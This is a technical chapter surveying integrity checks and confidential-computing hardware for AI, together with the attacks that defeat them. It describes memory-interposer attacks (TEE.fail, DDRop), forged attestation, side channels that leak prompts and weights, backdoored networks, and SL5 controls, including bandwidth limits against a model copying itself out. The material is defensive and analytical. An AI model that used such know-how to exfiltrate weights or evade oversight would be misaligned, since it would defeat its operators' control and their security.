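### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product far more cheaply than by computing it again. Suppose a GPU claims that AB = C. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and tests whether

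A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying B by r first gives a single column, so the checker never has to multiply two matrices. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94), so the checker finds the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the checker misses the error because the second column of C, which contains it, is multiplied by zero.

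A wrong product passes at most half the time. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of its entry j can make that row of Dr zero. After k independent tests,

P(a wrong product passes every test) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. One test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 6 × 4,096² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁸ operations, or less than a thousandth as many. Twenty tests reduce the chance of missing an error to below one in a million and take about 1.5% as many operations as the full multiplication. A single test gives about the same chance if the entries of r are picked from a million different numbers instead of two.

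The saving disappears when a language model generates one word for one user, because B is then a single column and A(Br) takes as much work as AB. To restore the saving, the checker can choose a random row r, compute rA once in advance from a good copy of the weights, and later test whether (rA)B = rC. For one column and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, that test takes about 16,000 operations, compared with 34 million for the multiplication.

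This version also detects more. The two sides will almost certainly differ if a bit in a weight has flipped in the GPU's memory since the checker prepared rA, if the arithmetic goes wrong, or if an intruder has altered the multiplication code, as in the GPUBreach attack. The checker has to run outside the GPU and keep r secret, because someone who knows r can construct an error that passes.

Tramèr and Boneh built a system around this test in *Slalom* (2019). A neural network runs slowly inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, so Slalom's program in the TEE sends the large multiplications to a fast, untrusted GPU. The program checks the results with Freivalds's method and does the remaining steps itself. It also adds random numbers to the inputs before sending them and removes their effect from the results, so the GPU never receives the real data.

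Rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ even if the GPU has made no mistake, because they add the same numbers in a different order. In FP16, for example, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 2,048 unchanged, but adding 1 and 1 first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. The checker could ignore small differences, but then it would also miss small errors, and Xia and colleagues' results for queries and keys suggest that inconspicuous errors can matter, at least in training. Slalom avoids the problem by converting the weights and inputs to whole numbers and calculating with them exactly, though the conversion loses some precision.

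Slalom also has to move the inputs and results of every layer between the processor and the GPU. For a large language model, moving this data could easily take longer than the multiplications. GPUs with their own TEE have since become a simpler way to keep data from the operator, but they don't detect wrong arithmetic. A provider might therefore still use Freivalds's test on a sample of multiplications to look for defective chips. The tank's network is small enough that a second processor can repeat the whole calculation from its own copy of the weights.

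## Whether trusted hardware holds against someone who has the machine

A checksum or a repeated multiplication can be trusted only as much as the computer that runs it, and in a rented data centre somebody else owns that computer. Cloud companies advertise confidential computing as the solution because it should keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud company.

The operator's technicians can open any server in the building. Intel and AMD exclude many physical attacks from their *threat models*, which describe the attacks a design should withstand. Supporters of trusted hardware consider this limit reasonable because data centres have guards and locks. Sceptics reply that it leaves customers exposed to the operator, the adversary they paid to keep out. Supervising software that looks for wrong outputs can't solve this problem, because an operator can copy the model's weights without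 causing one.

### Four attacks on server memory

A confidential virtual machine stores most of its data in encrypted form in memory modules that plug into slots near the processor. An *interposer* is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or interfere with the encrypted traffic.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Four attacks published since September 2025 cost $1,000 or less. Between them, they targeted Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is the generation before it.

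| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Reading and changing SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | about $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Private memory and forged measurements on TDX |

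The price range for the first two comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Battering RAM's developers say on their website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), that their device behaves normally and passes every check while the server starts, then turns malicious when a switch is flipped. A check at startup therefore can't find it. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack leaves no trace.

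WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. They work because the memory encryption is deterministic. The encrypted pattern C depends on the key K, the address a and the data x, and on nothing else:

C = E(K, a, x)

If a program stores the same number at the same address twice, the same encrypted pattern appears both times. An observer can't decrypt it directly, but may be able to work out which pattern stands for which value if the program could only have stored one of a few values there. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major cause of Battering RAM as well.

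Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract the key that certifies a processor's attestation reports from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted data from the host's software. In their own summary, the team claims to have taken attestation keys only from Intel, though some accounts of TEE.fail say they came from both makers. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's core. That requirement would stop a burglar, but the machine's operator already has this control.

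DDRop drops chosen writes to memory without needing to read the encrypted traffic. Suppose the customer-service assistant's interpreter lowers its refund limit from €500 to €50. If DDRop drops that write, the memory still holds the encrypted €500, and the processor decrypts it without detecting an error. The encryption lacks *freshness*, a guarantee that the data is the latest version.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used lost writes to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode under TDX's default settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They could then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore everything without changing the victim's attestation status. They also forged the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. In the earlier toy example, this would mean that the signed report showed 18 when the register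 should have held 72 because of the altered driver.

The $159 covers parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not labour or development. The team has published the plans and firmware, so later attackers don't have to pay for development. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active attack of this kind on DDR5. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's processors is more limited.

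Intel and AMD both answered that DDRop falls outside their threat models. Intel had said much the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a 2021 document. It did not plan to register either as a vulnerability. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would provide no mitigation for TEE.fail.

Intel recommended a stronger mode, *cryptographic integrity*, against attacks like Battering RAM. It lists the mode for two newer processor families, but these use DDR5, so the advice doesn't help owners of the DDR4 servers that Battering RAM broke. On DDR5, the mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine. The vendors' replies are consistent with their technical documents but much harder to reconcile with an advertisement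 that promises protection from the operator.

### A stolen key works on other machines

TEE.fail made the Nvidia GPU's report nearly useless as evidence without breaking the GPU itself. The key broker that holds the assistant's model key requires evidence from both the processor and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's part with the stolen attestation key and added a genuine GPU report from a different computer, and the combination passed verification. They ran a programming notebook and a front end for a language model this way, with no TEE protection. An operator who did this to the assistant's provider could obtain the key to the weights and read the customers' e-mails.

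The stolen key can sign false reports on any processor, so an attacker may not need to enter the data centre where the assistant runs. He can buy one suitable server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine. If the broker accepts every genuine Intel processor, it will accept reports signed with that key, however well the data centre is guarded.

Connections can also end up at the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet traffic. A client could verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one, because the protocol checks which software is running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation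 evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

Some attacks don't require physical access to a server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software-only attack from ETH Zurich that forged SEV-SNP attestation reports and read protected memory. It succeeded every time on the Zen 5 processors tested. The attacker controls the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model explicitly treats as untrusted, so AMD accepted this attack as a vulnerability and issued updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted the secret seed behind the attestation key on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. An update can fix the vulnerability that exposed the seed, but an attacker who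 copied the seed would still have it.

The dispute about physical access covers only some of the recorded failures. Confidential virtual machines are supposed to withstand a malicious host, but they have sometimes failed to.

### Leaks from a chip that works correctly

Side channels pose a different problem, because they can leak information even when the protection works as designed. Ryan Hurst, a security specialist who has deployed confidential computing, discusses the most relevant case for a language model in *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (Hurst, 2026). An attack called TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a virtual machine protected by TDX.

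Before a model can read a prompt, a program called the tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and different words lead it to different parts of memory. The host can't read those parts, but it can observe which 64-byte blocks the tokenizer visits and work out the words from the pattern. A protected GPU doesn't prevent this, because the lookup runs on the ordinary processor. Programmers could probably prevent the leak by writing a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, though it would be slower.

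Weights can leak too. Hurst mentions HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. Small accelerators also give off electromagnetic radiation, which an attacker can measure at close range. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues measured it on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for devices about the size of the tank's controller. They recovered the network's structure, such as the type and size of each layer, with 99.91% accuracy, but not its weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used a similar method to recover weights from the convolutional layers of networks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers with a GPU.

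Both measurements require physical access to the hardware. The results are a concern for a company that puts a valuable model in its customers' devices, but they are weak evidence about a hosted language model, which has billions of weights spread over several large chips that serve many people at once. The Hermes attack, which recovers whole networks from unencrypted traffic between host and GPU, is probably more relevant to data centres, and encrypting that connection addresses it.

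### Hurst's criticism and the case for higher costs

Hurst counts more than 50 distinct attacks on trusted execution environments since 2017. As with the 114 flaws in Nvidia's bulletin, the number depends on how hard people look, and Hurst says it doesn't mean the technology is broken. He argues that the attacks stem from how the hardware was designed and used. Intel designed SGX for desktop computers, where it might protect a film from the one person who owned the machine. Cloud companies then used it on servers where strangers share a processor and the owner may be the adversary. Later designs were made with the cloud in mind but still share caches and other parts of the processor with the host. Hurst therefore expects more attacks, whether or not the individual flaws are fixed.

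He is just as critical of attestation in practice. Hurst says most manufacturers of servers and operating systems don't publish the reference values that a verifier needs. Nor can a customer easily make a complete list. With three versions of the firmware, two boot loaders, four operating-system kernels and three startup images, one server model can have

3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72

valid combinations, and five server models can have 360. Some machines also load their components in a varying order, and because each step of the register depends on the one before it, the same software can then produce different final values.

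Large attestation services avoid this problem by checking the log of individual startup events instead of the final value. The verifier recomputes the register from the log to check that nobody has altered the recorded fingerprints, then decides whether each item is acceptable. A new driver changes one entry instead of the whole result. But Hurst reports that many entries are in undocumented formats that only the manufacturer can interpret. In a survey he cites, 84% of IT leaders named validating attestation as their main obstacle.

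This criticism applies to some components more than others. Nvidia publishes reference values for its GPU drivers and firmware, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are small isolated virtual machines, have one expected measurement for each image. The criticism applies most to the ordinary computer around the accelerator. That computer also provides the evidence that TEE.fail forged.

Hurst also gives the best defence of confidential computing. It stops anyone who takes over the host's software from simply reading a customer's memory. The attacker instead needs a side channel, an interposer or a broken root key, all of which are much harder to get. Most organisations worry about curious administrators and ordinary intruders, and Hurst considers the technology a significant improvement against both.

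This seems right, but how much the extra effort and expense help depends on what the attacker wants. A technician who wants one customer's e-mails has to find the right server, install a device and avoid being caught, all for a modest reward. A thief who wants the weights of a leading model gains far more and can use any one of thousands of servers. Having to spend $159 won't deter him. The difficulty of reaching a server unobserved may stop him, but that protection comes from the building's security rather than from the chip.

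Hurst advises customers to assume that the hardware's root of trust will eventually fail and to change their secrets regularly, so that a key stolen later exposes less. This works for passwords and encryption keys but not for model weights, because a thief who has copied a model can use the copy until the model is out of date.

### Memory that detects old data

Engineers know how to add the missing freshness. The processor keeps a counter for each small block of memory and raises it at every write. It stores a tag beside the data, which it computes from a secret key:

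tag = MAC(K, address, counter, data)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that nobody can compute without the key. If an interposer drops a write, the old data still has its old MAC, but the counter has increased, so the check fails. Also including the counter in the encryption makes the same value encrypt differently each time it is written, which removes the repeated patterns that TEE.fail relied on.

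The counters take up too much space to keep inside the processor. A terabyte of memory contains 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, blocks of 64 bytes, so if each block's counter takes 7 bytes, the counters fill 120 GB. They have to go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them with old counters. A second set of counters must therefore protect the first, a third must protect the second, and so on, forming a tree whose top stays inside the chip. If each counter block covers eight blocks below it, the tree needs 12 levels for a terabyte, compared with 8 for 512 MB. In the worst case, the processor checks every level each time it accesses memory, although it can skip levels it has recently checked.

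Intel's SGX for personal computers had protection of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped it from the server version to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* says that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance, and that waiting for a robust hardware fix in 2026 is unrealistic. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors through an update. Customers will therefore face this weakness for at least as long as the current servers remain in use.

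### Accelerators that don't trust the host

Another way to deal with a vulnerable processor is to stop relying on it. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a design in which the only trusted part is the accelerator, here Huawei's Ascend 910A. An earlier version was called Ascend-CC. The model's owner and the customer each send encrypted data that only the accelerator can read. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the data, computes the answer, and encrypts it before the host regains access.

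The host still sends the list of tasks that make up the model, and a malicious host could add a task that copies the weights out. The accelerator therefore verifies the list before running it, much as the gate in WADJET checks a complete job.

TEE.fail's route to the GPU would not work against this design, because the design has no processor evidence to forge. It also seems to add little processing time. An input of about 2,000 tokens took 0.028% longer to process with an 8-billion-weight model and 0.91% longer with a very small one. These figures exclude one-time set-up, and they aren't directly comparable with the performance losses on Nvidia's systems, which researchers measured under a stream of requests from many users.

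The design has several limits. Only one customer can use the accelerator at a time, which costs money but avoids the problems that other customers caused on shared GPUs. The design does not cover side channels or outages. The prototype has 32 GB of memory, while a model with 70 billion weights needs about 147 GB in 16-bit form, so a large model would need several accelerators with protected links among them. Most of the team works for Huawei, which makes the chip. The whole design also depends on one root key inside the accelerator. The attack on EPYC Milan showed that such keys can leak, though it doesn't show that this one would.

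### Tamper detection and guarded sites

A device can also react when somebody opens it. IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s, erased its keys if anyone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a newer version, AMD's Versal TR chips, which have a second layer of silicon on their back that detects physical attacks. The chip won't start if someone removes that layer. AMD expects to deliver samples in the second half of 2027 and warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

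These chips suit industrial equipment like the tank's controller. A large server is harder to seal, since technicians have to replace its memory modules and fans. A sensor on the back of a chip also wouldn't detect an interposer in a memory slot several centimetres away.

For servers, the practical response has been to check who is looking after the machine. After TEE.fail, some services began to verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses how to provide assurance that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation holding a machine should vouch for it. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify their machines by the certificates they hold.

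A list of approved processors stops an attacker with a server in his garage, because his processor isn't on it. It offers much less protection against the operator, who controls the listed machines and perhaps the list itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a contractor, someone who handles the machine in transit, or police with a court order might also gain access to a guarded server. The customer could ask an independent auditor to inspect and seal the racks, but he would then have to trust the auditor and the seal, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

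For the customer-service assistant, trusted hardware still keeps out most administrators who work through software, and an approved list keeps out most impostors. But the hardware does not reliably keep out an operator willing to send a technician with an interposer. A provider that can't accept this risk should own its servers, or at least choose an operator it would trust with the unprotected data.

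The tank is almost the reverse case. Someone who has opened the controller's cabinet can flood the plant without breaking a chip, by connecting the valve directly to a power supply. Protection against physical attacks on the chip would mainly keep him from copying the network, and the plant has little reason to pay for that unless the network is valuable.

### A valid report about a bad controller

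If none of these attacks happens and the tank's attestation report is genuine, the report proves that certain code loaded a certain file of weights on a certain chip. The controller's safety is a separate claim that needs separate evidence, though people often take the report as proof of it.

| Situation at the tank | Attestation | Network's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor trained the network for the old, smaller pump | Passes | Opens the valve for too long |
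| Someone planted a hidden trigger during training | Passes | Opens the valve fully when the trigger appears |
| An intruder makes the level sensor read low | Passes | Responds sensibly to a false level |
| Engineers installed a harmless driver update before adding it to the list | Fails | Correct |

In the second row, the network has a *backdoor*, a harmful response that it learned in training and gives only to a particular input. Fingerprinting the weights doesn't help if the backdoor was already there when the engineers approved them, because the fingerprint only ensures that every plant receives the approved weights, including the backdoor.

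Testing may not find the backdoor either. Suppose the network reads the last three water levels, each to the nearest millimetre between 0 and 10 m, and the backdoor responds to one combination of readings. There are about 10¹² possible combinations, so a million random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. But whoever controls the level sensor can produce it at any time.

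Attestation can cover more than a fingerprint. *PAL*M* (2026) develops ways to attest properties of large models, so that a customer doesn't have to take the provider's word for them. If the tank's vendor attested its tests this way, the plant would know that this network had really undergone the million tests and passed them all. This helps against a vendor who lies about testing, but it doesn't show how the network would handle the combination that nobody tried. *PAL*M* assumes that Nvidia's H100 is trustworthy and excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs, so the evidence is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it.

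The supervisor doesn't need information about the trigger. If the backdoor opens the valve at 7 m, the supervisor still closes it at the usual threshold of 9.2 m, as long as it has its own sensor. Attestation can confirm at startup that this is the supervisor the engineers approved, but the engineers have to show by other means that the threshold is right.

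## What standards ask of hardware and supervisors

A plant that buys the tank's controller can seldom inspect the chip or recalculate the supervisor's threshold, but it can require the vendor to follow a standard. Security committees wrote most of the standards for the hardware a model runs on, and safety committees wrote most of those for the programs that supervise it, so a buyer needs several documents and has to work out how they fit together.

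### ETSI's survey of hardware in 2022

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022) covers general-purpose and specialised chips. It reviews the attacks hardware can prevent, the weaknesses hardware adds, and ways to use AI to find bad chips. It is a survey by ETSI's members and contains no requirements.

In 2022, each manufacturer had its own TEE design, and most were incompatible with each other. A TEE also doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the program it runs. ETSI therefore says a TEE should ideally run only programs that have been checked and found free of vulnerabilities, but nobody can check a neural network that thoroughly. ETSI also repeats advice from NIST, the US standards institute, to keep roots of trust small.

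ETSI's members knew of no TEE for specialised AI hardware such as TPUs. They expected adding one to be technically straightforward, since designers of new chips don't have to stay compatible with old ones. Nvidia released confidential computing on the H100 a year later, but Google's TPUs still lacked it in October 2025, so adding it was either harder than ETSI expected or less urgent for some manufacturers.

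ETSI lists five features of hardware vulnerabilities:

- fixes are often only partial, whereas software is relatively easy to patch;
- some attacks take a prohibitive amount of effort, so analysts need a numerical estimate of it;
- the vulnerable chip may be hard to reach, especially in a physical plant;
- hardware faces some threats that software does not, such as counterfeiting, and these differ between industries;
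- hardware has many layers, and no single company can see into most of them.

The list is still relevant. Each manufacturer had to find its own remedy for LeftoverLocals, and Gu and colleagues had to intercept traffic to learn how Nvidia's firmware works. The estimate of effort is the hardest part to keep current, because equipment for intercepting memory traffic has become much cheaper.

ETSI also describes *hardware Trojans*, malicious circuits added to a chip during design or manufacture. Roughly like a backdoor in a network, a Trojan stays inactive until a rare condition triggers it, so ordinary tests seldom reveal it. Some detection methods train a classifier on the power consumption of clean chips and look for chips that differ, but the classifier can lose accuracy as the factory's process changes. Secure boot can't catch a Trojan because the altered chip performs the check.

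### From a framework to requirements

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (GR SAI 009, 2023) proposed a framework of hardware and basic software to protect models and data in storage and in use. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, May 2026) turned this framework into requirements. It reuses the 2023 threat analysis unchanged, which predates the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card and the recent attacks on server memory.

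The specification divides a platform into three layers. The hardware layer contains the processors, accelerators, storage and network equipment. The basic software layer contains the operating system, the chip's programming tools and the software that divides a machine among users. The application enabling layer contains the deep-learning frameworks and the management software. On top of this, the platform offers seven security services:

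- protection of models and data in storage and transmission;
- protection during processing;
- isolation between customers who share an accelerator;
- recovery of interrupted training;
- detection of attacks on a running model;
- protection of logs;
- a *model bill of materials*, which lists the datasets, earlier models and other ingredients that went into a model.

An annex describes 13 hardware components that provide these services. The host and the accelerator each have five: a root of trust, a module with the first startup code, a unique key, a TEE, and a module for secure communication. The other three separate customers who share an accelerator, detect hardware faults, and keep a minimal system ready for recovery.

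In ETSI's procedure for confidential computing, the host's TEE requests measurements from the accelerator's TEE and verifies them. Encrypting the link between the two is optional because the administrator can isolate it instead. Since the host verifies the accelerator, the procedure is only as reliable as the host's TEE.

### Mandatory and advised measures

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements a platform must meet to conform and "should" for recommendations. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it.

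| Subject | Mandatory ("shall") | Advised ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Secure boot | |
| Access | No debug ports left open after manufacture, no remote login with full rights | |
| Model and datasets | Secrecy in storage and transmission | Integrity check before inference, hardware-bound decryption |
| Processing | A secure, isolated environment | A protected link between processor and accelerator, resistance to floods of requests |
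| Shared accelerators | Isolation between customers, a limit on each customer's share | Isolation by hardware instead of software |
| Logs | Records of events that concern AI assets, restricted access | Protection against later changes |
| Faults | Recovery of interrupted training | Monitoring of accelerator health, a safe mode |
| Attacks | | Detection of intrusions and of attacks on the model |
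| Origin of the model | | A model bill of materials |

A platform that keeps the weights secret can therefore conform even if it never checks whether someone has altered them. That suits a company whose model is its most valuable asset. For the tank, a wrong output matters far more than a stolen copy, so detecting altered weights should take priority over keeping them secret.

ETSI requires secure boot but not the hardware that should anchor it. It gives a Trusted Platform Module as one example of a way to meet the requirement, and in March 2026 its committee replaced "shall" with "should" throughout the annex on components. A supplier could presumably keep its secure boot program in ordinary rewritable memory and still claim conformance. Supporters of trusted hardware would be unlikely to accept this, because an intruder who can rewrite the first program that runs can remove every later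 check.

ETSI prefers isolation that gives each customer dedicated computing units and memory, but isolation by software also meets the mandatory requirement. LeftoverLocals and the flaw in Nvidia's vGPU software show how software isolation can fail. This matters mainly for the customer-service assistant, because the plant's controller has only one user.

ETSI advises that the platform monitor an accelerator's temperature and power, and automatically reduce performance or move work elsewhere when something looks wrong. This could prevent many breakdowns, but a chip that silently miscalculates may have a normal temperature. The specification doesn't mention error-correcting memory, checksums during operation or repeated calculations, which catch such faults. Automatic adjustment also gives an attacker something new to manipulate. The 2022 survey had already warned that attackers can cause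 faults through the circuits that adjust an accelerator's voltage and clock.

To counter attacks on the running model, ETSI suggests adding one or more AI models that look for suspicious inputs and results. The detector shouldn't need access to the protected model's internals, so it can work with any model on the platform. However, engineers can't verify a neural detector any better than the network it monitors, and Willison's objection to filters applies to it too. The specification has no equivalent of a conventional supervisor.

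An attacked platform should be able to fall back on a safe mode, a minimal system that restores it to a known state. One of the informative annexes recommends the baseboard management controller for this. That component had the MegaRAC flaw, so an operator who follows this advice needs to protect the management network at least as well as the platform itself.

A bill of materials helps investigators trace a bad model to a poisoned dataset. It can also show attackers which public model a company started with, so they can use a copy to prepare an attack. ETSI recommends keeping sensitive entries private and leaving out what the application doesn't need.

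TS 104 033 also maps the computing platform's services to individual provisions of EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline for the security of AI models and systems. The mapping gives the platform the role of a system operator. For instance, the log service and the bill of materials help create an audit trail, and training recovery helps with disaster recovery. But TS 104 033 only recommends that the platform support the baseline, so a product can conform to the specification without meeting all of EN 304 223.

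EN 304 223 calls for operators to detect sudden or gradual changes in a system's behaviour. ETSI assigns this task to the service that detects attacks, which seems a doubtful match because behaviour can change without an attack. The compiler bug in Anthropic's postmortem changed a model's behaviour in this way, and a detector that looks for malicious inputs would have missed it.

### A draft for the most capable attackers

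ETSI wrote for ordinary data centres and edge computers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take to keep the weights of a leading model from a government. It is named after the highest security level in RAND's 2024 report. Version 0.1 of the draft appeared in March 2026. A non-profit task force wrote it with security staff from AI companies, and aims to let those companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

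The adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use the infrastructure of a state. Against such an attacker, the draft requires accelerators that protect the model even when the host is under the attacker's control:

- The accelerator has an identity from the factory, its own storage for keys and the ability to attest.
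- It blocks the host from its memory, and no setting on the host can override this.
- It encrypts all traffic to other accelerators.
- It resists tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores.
- It runs only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a job.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the ordinary processor, as they do in ETSI's procedure. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Current products also don't prevent *composition attacks*, in which a host combines harmless operations into a harmful sequence. For example, one approved operation might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might send a finished answer to the host. Both have legitimate uses, but a host could combine them to send out the weights.

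The draft mentions two possible remedies. The accelerator could check the whole sequence, as Ascend-CC does. Or engineers could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. The second approach takes more programming but doesn't require a new chip. New hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to approach chip makers now. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

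One of its simplest measures works like the tank's overflow pipe. All machines that handle the weights sit in one isolated area, and hardware limits how much data can leave it per second. If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is B bytes a second, a thief needs at least

T = S / B

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and outgoing data is limited to 100 kB a second, enough for about 17,000 words of text. Stealing the weights would then take 116 days, even if the thief had the whole connection and nobody noticed. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 first would cut this to 29 days. The draft leaves the exact limit open, and the measure works only if the model is much larger than the results people need from it. The limit also applies to a model that tries to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as an insider threat but have not yet written measures specifically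 for it.

For connections between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so an attacker has to break both. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to estimate the chance of that by multiplying the probabilities of breaking each device.

The task force built its draft on a NIST catalogue of security controls and noted where AI needs something different. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends much the same approach until a dedicated standard exists. The draft's main weakness is probably enforcement, because a company's own security chief or site manager certifies the building. The task force itself asks whether such a certificate gives meaningful assurance.

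### Safety standards for a component that nobody can verify

None of these security documents requires proof that the model's outputs are correct. Safety standards have to address correctness directly because they concern physical harm.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers three uses of AI. AI can carry out a safety function itself, engineers can use it to design one, or it can control the equipment while a conventional safety function keeps that equipment safe, which is the arrangement on the tank.

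TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, developers can apply existing safety standards in full. For Class II, they can't, but they can compensate with additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody has yet found a sufficient set of methods. A large neural network that carried out a safety function by itself could easily fall into Class III. If the network isn't part of the safety function, its class matters much less.

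The network can still make the safety function's job harder. If it lets the water reach the supervisor's threshold *d* times a year, and the supervisor fails with probability *q* each time, the number of floods per year is

f = d · q

With one such event a year and a supervisor that fails one time in 100, the plant would flood once every 100 years on average. If a new network reaches the threshold 12 times a year, the interval shrinks to about eight years, even with the same supervisor. Engineers who replace the network should therefore recalculate the risk, though they don't have to redo the proof of the recoverable region.

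An attacker can raise *d* much further. Suppose an intruder controls the network and can fill the tank to the threshold once an hour. With the same supervisor, and if failures are independent, the expected time to a flood is about four days. A safety calculation based on past accidents would miss this, and a security standard for protecting the weights would not include such a calculation.

A newer series, TS 22440, is meant to take the subject further. Part 2 gives guidance, and its proposed scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* again includes conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. Another ISO/IEC scope statement for the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety, so the series may narrow the gap between security and safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the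 examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, so engineers could not yet rely on the complete series.

ASTM F3269, an American aircraft standard, offers the most direct way to handle a component that nobody can verify. It calls this component the complex function and surrounds it with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers must assure these surrounding parts to the level required for the hazard, but the complex function can have less assurance. The design is essentially the Simplex architecture. The standard also covers the inputs the monitor relies on, such as the tank's level reading.

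These safety documents offer little for the customer-service assistant, whose mistakes, such as a wrong date for a deadline, cause no physical harm.

### NIST's drafts and European law

NIST released a preliminary draft of its AI cybersecurity profile in December 2025. The profile adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and adds priorities. The framework calls for organisations to keep an inventory of their hardware and check that it is authentic before they use it, but it doesn't require a root of trust or a TEE.

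*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is NIST's more specific work on hardware. Guo and Tomlinson list altered firmware, leftover data in GPU memory, Rowhammer and silent data corruption among the threats, and give roots of trust, confidential computing and redundancy as partial solutions. They recommend human approval before a new model goes into service. They also suggest that if a machine fails during training, the surviving ones recompute only the lost part of the step. These are draft recommendations, which were open to public comment until 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established standards, which is consistent with the state of the other documents.

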